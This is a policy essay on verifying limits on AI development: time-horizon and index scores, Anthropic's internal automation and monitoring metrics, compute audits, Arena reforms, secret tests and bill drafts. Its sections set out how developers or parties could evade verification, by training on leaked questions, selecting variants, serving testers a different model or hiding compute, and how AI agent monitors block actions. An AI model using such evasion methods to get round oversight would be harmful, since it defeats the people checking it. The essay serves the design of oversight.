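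Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that needs judgment, such as choosing a research direction.

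Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the charts mislead people about real work for a similar reason. He converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He criticizes the extrapolation from ECI scores more than METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a gap that large suggests that a government shouldn't take a one-month time horizon to mean that an AI can do a month of a researcher's job.

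METR can test public models with the access any customer has. It needs the developer's permission to test unreleased models, and developers sometimes give it. Both METR and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

### Automation, oversight and the division of compute

An agreement meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development might require measurements of the work inside a company as well as of its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

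To measure AI's role in its work, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

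No leaderboard measures anything like this. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artifact of grading. The exact level is less reliable, because Claude graded its own role using records that Anthropic selected, and whether AI "led" a task or only "collaborated" is often a matter of opinion. If an agreement capped the share at 30%, for example, a company could stay within the cap by having a person formally approve more decisions.

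A live monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which went to human reviewers. These figures do not measure how much misbehavior the monitoring misses.

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Dean and Larsen have worked out a possible way to verify it. Each company would log who ran every workload, on which chips, for how long and with what code or data. It would then sort the workloads into those that could make AI more capable and those that couldn't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, so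 that readers could judge whether the sorting was honest. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

In one example, a company that normally uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable cuts this to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The cut would limit experiments with new algorithms, which neither a loss limit nor a ranking does directly. It would also apply to work on a secret model, even if the auditor never learned what the model could do.

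A limit set as a share of compute has to fall as total compute grows. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 20% of next year's compute would be more than the 66% it might have used this year.

The error in an audit also grows with the company's total compute. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could achieve an error of 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, it comes to about $600 million a quarter at Anthropic's recent rate of spending, enough to pay for six training runs of 10^26 FLOP at MIRI's prices. An audit with that margin could confirm that a company had broadly changed what it was doing but could easily miss one large run. Dean and Larsen also worry that a company could use compute elsewhere and leave it out of its logs, or label research as something else.

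### Checks that need no consent

All of the inside measures depend on the developer's cooperation to some degree:

| Measure | Who produces it | Who can check it | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The developer | Only people the developer admits | Yes, if the developer includes them |
| AECI | Anthropic | Only people Anthropic admits, except by comparing public models with the ECI | Yes, if Anthropic includes them |
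| METR's time horizon | METR | Other testers, by giving public models similar tasks | Only with the developer's permission |
| Anthropic's September metrics | Anthropic, using Claude as grader | Outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to admit | Covers work on them but gives no scores |
| Division of compute | The developer | An outside auditor, under Dean and Larsen's proposal | Covers compute spent on them but gives no scores |
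| Public rankings | Arena, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI | Anyone who can use the models, by running other tests | Rarely |

Anthropic says it will give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would be a large improvement on published figures, but the evaluators may not be able to share what they find. A rival government would probably want to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment before accepting that assessment's result.

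A treaty could make access compulsory, which would remove much of rankings' advantage. Until then, and in any country that refuses to join, outsiders can still test released models by buying access to commercial ones or downloading open-weight ones. A developer could refuse to serve known testers, but it would have to identify them among its other customers.

Outsiders can also compare public scores with a company's own figures. Anthropic's AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best score rose from 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 by early September, or about 18 points a year. The difference could be innocent, because AECI uses other tests, its points may be a different size, and Anthropic's trend includes unreleased models. Outsiders can't determine the cause from the public scores, but a verifier can ask Anthropic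 about this specific discrepancy, and Epoch AI didn't need Anthropic's permission to publish the scores.

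## How a ranking could trigger an inquiry under an agreement

The parties to an agreement would have to decide in advance which scores justify questioning a developer, because otherwise each side would probably question only its rivals. Their decision depends on whether they use a score as proof that a party broke the agreement, as a trigger (a rule, agreed in advance, that a certain observation starts an inquiry), or as background for deciding where to set the limits.

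### Proof, trigger or background

A score can come close to proving a violation only if the agreement limits capability itself. A valid score is a lower bound on what a developer can build, so if a new model scores well above a fixed limit, its developer has exceeded that limit, whatever method they used. If the agreement limits compute or research, the score doesn't measure what the agreement restricts, and the verifier has to infer the violation.

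General rankings are also poorly suited to monitoring limits on particular dangers. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that companies' own safety policies most often use capability thresholds, and gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. A model's rank on Arena, however high, would not show that it had reached that threshold.

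Rankings used as background information can contain more errors, because the parties would look at many models over several years and a few false votes would hardly change the trend. An agreement like MIRI's would also improve the evidence by requiring developers to declare their larger permitted runs. The governing body would then know how much compute went into each declared model and could compare it with the model's score. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP scored higher every year, methods would be improving despite the restrictions on research, and the body could lower the compute limits.

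MIRI says compute-based forecasts don't work well for the field as a whole today because algorithms and data keep improving. It thinks "some solid predictions" might become possible if a halt largely stopped that improvement. Someone would still have to show that the tests matched real-world capability, which MIRI calls notoriously difficult. If a party cheated by declaring only a tenth of its compute, its methods would look ten times as efficient as they were, and the body might lower the limit for everyone.

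Fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable if an inquiry takes little effort and can clear an innocent party. Their likely frequency is easiest to see under an agreement that limits compute.

### Inferring compute from a score

Suppose a party has agreed to train nothing with more than 10^24 FLOP. It releases a model that scores the same as one that took 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. If methods hadn't improved, the new model would also have needed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. But methods do improve, and the estimates of how fast differ widely:

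| Yearly saving in compute | Saving over two years | Compute the new model would need | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 times too much |
| 6× | 36× | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Almost 3 times too much |
| 20× | 400× | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | A quarter of the limit |

The same score therefore suggests a clear violation, a marginal one or none. The break-even rate is tenfold a year, well within the range Ho and colleagues found.

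The verifier could assume the highest of these rates and ask questions only when a model matched one that had taken more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. This would prevent most false accusations. But if the true rate were sixfold, a party could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times the limit, without being questioned.

Errors in the score make the inference less reliable. Suppose that before the agreement, the leading developers were increasing their training compute fourfold a year while methods became six times as efficient. A year of progress at the frontier would be worth a 24-fold increase in compute, and half a year would be worth about fivefold. If leaked questions made the new model look half a year more advanced than it was, correcting for this would lower the estimate in the middle row of the table from 2.8 × 10^24 to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would no longer indicate a violation.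 Epoch AI's error range for Gemini 3 Pro covered almost half a year of progress by itself.

The verifier also needs to know how much compute the older model actually used, because an overestimate can make a compliant party look guilty. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people often overestimate the compute behind its models, and that in many cases the true figure was far below 10^26 FLOP. If the older model in the example had used a third of the assumed 10^26 FLOP, the sixfold rate would put the new one at about 9 × 10^23, just within the limit.

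Distillation could also explain the score. If distillation saved as much compute for a modern model as it did for DistilBERT, a factor of 33, that saving and two years of progress at even the fourfold annual rate would together reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 500. To tell whether this complied with the agreement, the verifier would need to know whether it allowed distillation from older models and whether it counted the teacher's compute.

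A simpler innocent explanation is possible under MIRI's draft, which lets people keep models from before the agreement and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. A party could take its own old 10^26 FLOP model, improve it within that allowance and release it under a new name. The renamed model would match the older model's score, and the party would have broken no rule.

Research controls make a high score more informative. Suppose the agreement took effect one year before the model's release, and efficiency rose sixfold in the year before it but only 1.5-fold in the year after. Efficiency gains would explain a factor of 9, leaving the model about 11 times over the limit. If the developer said it had found a better method since the agreement began, it would be admitting to another violation, because monitors under MIRI's draft would flag any newer algorithm. The remaining innocent explanations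 would be distillation (if the agreement allowed it), an older model under a new name, or an error in the score. An inspector could check each from training records.

### How often would an alarm be right?

The value of a trigger depends on how often it catches cheating and how often it goes off by mistake. Nobody has measured either rate, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 5% of parties cheat in a given year, and the alarm sounds for 30% of those that cheat and 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 cases, each covering one party for one year:

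| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Complying | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Share cheating | 24% | 3.7% | 5% |

An alarm raises the verifier's estimated probability of cheating from 5% to 24%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 3.7%. About three of every four inquiries would involve an innocent party, and the alarm would miss 70% of the cheating.

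The alarm may still be useful, because the verifier would need about four inquiries to find one violation among parties that set it off, compared with about 27 among parties that didn't. Suppose inspectors then examined the training records, and these looked wrong for 80% of cheating parties and 5% of the others. Among the parties that set off the alarm, 12 cheating parties and about 2.4 innocent ones would fail this check, so the verifier could be about 83% confident that a party that failed had cheated. Most of the evidence would come from the records, but the inspectors would have used the score to choose which parties to examine.

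A stricter trigger would raise fewer false alarms. If it went off for 10% of cheating parties and 0.5% of the others, just over half of its alarms would be correct, but it would catch only 5 of the 50 cheating parties. The looser trigger catches ten more but leads to about 53 extra inquiries, so it is the better choice if catching a violation is worth more than about five inquiries. That would probably be true if the violation could lead to a dangerous model and an inquiry meant a week of checking logs. It might not be true if each inquiry stopped a company's training for months.

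The rates also depend on how often the alarm could be triggered. If the 5% chance of a false alarm applies to each release instead of each year, and the errors are independent, a compliant developer with five releases a year has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm that year.

Cheating parties would also adapt. If they kept their scores down and the alarm caught only 10% of them, with the same 5% of false alarms, an alarm would raise the probability of cheating to only 9.5%. The verifier might not notice, because the violations it missed would not appear in its statistics. It could also investigate a few parties at random to estimate how much cheating the trigger missed, though these inquiries would catch fewer violations per inspection. They would also give a party that stayed just below the trigger some reason to worry.

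### What the rule would have to say

The Frontier Model Forum warns that without thresholds set in advance, safety decisions may become more ad hoc. The same is true between governments, and an inquiry that a published number triggers automatically is less of an accusation than one that a rival requests. A number is also harder to dispute than a promise. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on pretraining loss can be gamed, but less easily than a commitment to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete measure.

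Under a workable rule, an inquiry might begin when a party's new model beats a named older model on an agreed set of tests by more than the measurement error. The parties would have to specify the version of the tests, the effort setting and the date of the data. For an Arena score, they would also have to set how many votes the model needs after its release before the score counts. Requiring more votes would mean a longer wait, which would give a cheating developer more time to use the model.

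The rule should also specify what the party must do when a score triggers an inquiry. The party could sensibly start with a written answer listing the model's declared training compute, the older models it learned from and the methods used. If that didn't explain the score, inspectors could check the answer against chip logs. Stopping a training run would be justified only if the answer failed that check. With steps like these, a false alarm would mean some paperwork for a company, and a rival would gain less by deliberately causing one.

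Training logs could help inspectors tell the explanations apart. Kaplan notes that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the logs show an ordinary loss but the model scores unusually high, the likely causes are later training, distillation or leaked questions. If the loss is unusually low for the declared compute, inspectors should look for a better training method or undeclared compute.

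The Frontier Model Forum lists as open questions how to determine that someone has crossed a threshold and how to use different kinds of threshold together. A ranking could serve as a first filter, as compute thresholds do, but it would apply after training instead of before.

### The five reforms proposed for Arena

"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed five changes to Arena in 2025. Singh and colleagues wanted to make the ranking fair to developers, but several of the changes would also help a verifier.

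| Proposed reform | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Arena by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including private variants' | Best-of-N selection | Reveals unreleased products | Developers still get private results and may withdraw variants early |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Best-of-N selection and unequal access to data | Less feedback for developers | No fixed limit |
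| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Uneven removal of models | Keeps some less popular models running | May retire a model once its developer releases a newer one in the series |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Uneven error bars and unequal access to data | Shows users more models they may not like | "Typically uniform" chances, with adjustments |
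| List every removed model | Unannounced removals | Almost none | Keeps a public list |

Publishing every score would help the verifier most. It would show how much of a score came from selection and expose a developer that tested a strong variant but released a weak one to avoid an inquiry. But such a developer could have its own staff compare the variants instead of testing them privately on Arena. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing, including anonymity before a release, and publishing every score would make it less attractive to honest developers too.

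A limit of three variants would reduce the effect of selection by more than half. In the earlier example of variants that really differed, the best of three should score about 19 points above the average, compared with 45 for the best of 27. However, Singh and colleagues suggest limiting only the variants tested at the same time, so a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. At the pace of Google's "enigma" variant, each round might take only a few days. An agreement would therefore need to limit the total number of variants tested for each release.

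The retirement proposal would treat developers equally, but it would not preserve the models that a verifier needs. Singh and colleagues give the example of retiring the bottom 30% of each group. If this were repeated often enough, it would remove any reference model as newer models overtook it. The parties would have to pay Arena to keep the reference model in battles, along with enough other models to connect it to the newest ones.

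Choosing the most informative pairs would narrow the error bars on new models sooner, so a trigger could act sooner. It would also show those models more often, so someone casting false votes would need to start fewer battles to find the target. The extra honest votes would partly offset this. None of the five reforms deals with false votes directly or stops a developer from training on the prompts and votes it receives.

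### Secret tests run by the agreement's own body

The parties could avoid many of these problems by writing their own tests and keeping the questions secret. Developers couldn't train on the questions, and nobody could cast false votes. The testers would also need to be independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. An agreement between governments would need a similar body, with staff whom all the parties trusted.

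Test questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. It could search its records for the questions afterwards and train its next model on them. The testers would therefore need to write new questions for each round or run the model on their own machines, which would require the developer to hand over the weights. New questions for the most capable models are expensive because few people can write problems that hard and check the answers.

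A secret test also gives an accused party little chance to defend itself. The testers could reduce this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that the testers hadn't changed the questions to produce a particular result. But the testers would have to replace every set they published.

### Proof that the tested model is the deployed one

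Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick showed why a verifier needs to know which model it is testing. For an open-weight model, the tester can download the published file and test that. For a closed model, an inspector could compare a fingerprint of the weights on the test machine with one taken from the servers that customers use. The inspector would need access to the company's systems, and even an honest company may serve compressed copies whose fingerprints differ.

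Without access, testers can buy ordinary accounts and repeat the test. If a model gets about half of 800 questions right, two runs of it should differ by no more than about 5 percentage points 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that the models, their instructions or their effort settings were different. The check would catch a swap as large as Meta's but could miss a small one. The developer might also recognize the testers' accounts and serve them the approved model.

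Even if the tested model matches the public one, the company's own staff may use a different model. To find out, inspectors would need to see which models run inside the company, and they would then no longer depend on a public ranking.

### Agreement between several rankings

A rule could require two rankings to meet the trigger condition before an inquiry begins. This would prevent most inquiries caused by false votes or by tuning models to suit Arena's voters.

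A second ranking helps more if its errors are independent of the first's. With the invented rates above, one alarm raises suspicion to 24%. If a second ranking had the same rates and independent errors, a second alarm would raise suspicion to about 65%. If the two rankings shared some tests, however, the second alarm might follow the first for 90% of cheating parties and 60% of innocent ones, and suspicion would then rise to only 32%.

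Public test indices are probably closer to the second case, because they use similar problems and a leaked test can raise a model's score on every index that includes it. Arena and a set of secret tests would make a better pair because they fail for different reasons. Requiring both alarms would still miss more violations, since with independent errors only 9% of cheating parties would set off both, compared with 30% for either alone. The parties might prefer to send a written question after one alarm and inspectors only after two.

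The second measure could be a model's pretraining loss instead of a ranking. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on pretraining loss could be part of a good system for slowing AI development, although worse than other proposals by itself. A loss figure could strengthen or weaken the suspicion raised by a score, but only if the developer let inspectors measure it.

None of these safeguards can reveal a model that its developer keeps out of all testing, or show how much better a model could have scored if its developer hadn't deliberately weakened it. They also don't explain the hundredfold gap in the compute example, because even a perfect test wouldn't show whether the developer had used more chips or a better method.

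### What current drafts would measure

MIRI's explanation of the limits in its draft agreement relies on FLOP and doesn't mention public rankings. American proposals use several other measures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would count a company as a "frontier developer" only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would fall outside the definition whatever it built.

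*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three newer bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both would have independent organizations verify companies' compliance.

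The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes closest to a limit on capability growth. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of it on November 19, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The later discussion draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

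Hashim and colleagues don't say how CAISI would measure the rate of growth. The result would depend heavily on the choice of index, version and models. The words "specify" and "adhere to" leave room for companies to propose the measure themselves, and they would probably choose one that suited their own models. CAISI could avoid this by limiting inputs such as compute instead, but it would then face the efficiency problem again.

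The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI better evidence than a public ranking. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could therefore date a capability gain to when staff began using a model, which it can't do from public scores. A sudden rise in a public score would still be a useful check on those tests, especially if the evaluators had reported no unusual progress.

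Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At the recent rate of 15.5 ECI points a year, leading models would gain about 23 points in those 18 months, so a bound written into the rules now could be out of date before it took effect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants evaluators inside companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause but proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with evaluators inside the company, and he says a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry.

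If American companies accept inside evaluators, a trigger based on public scores would be most useful for countries where the evaluators can't go. Amodei supports coordination with China on AI safety and welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident reporting hotline between the two countries. Either government could use such a hotline to send its first written question about an unexplained score, long before either agreed to admit the other's inspectors.
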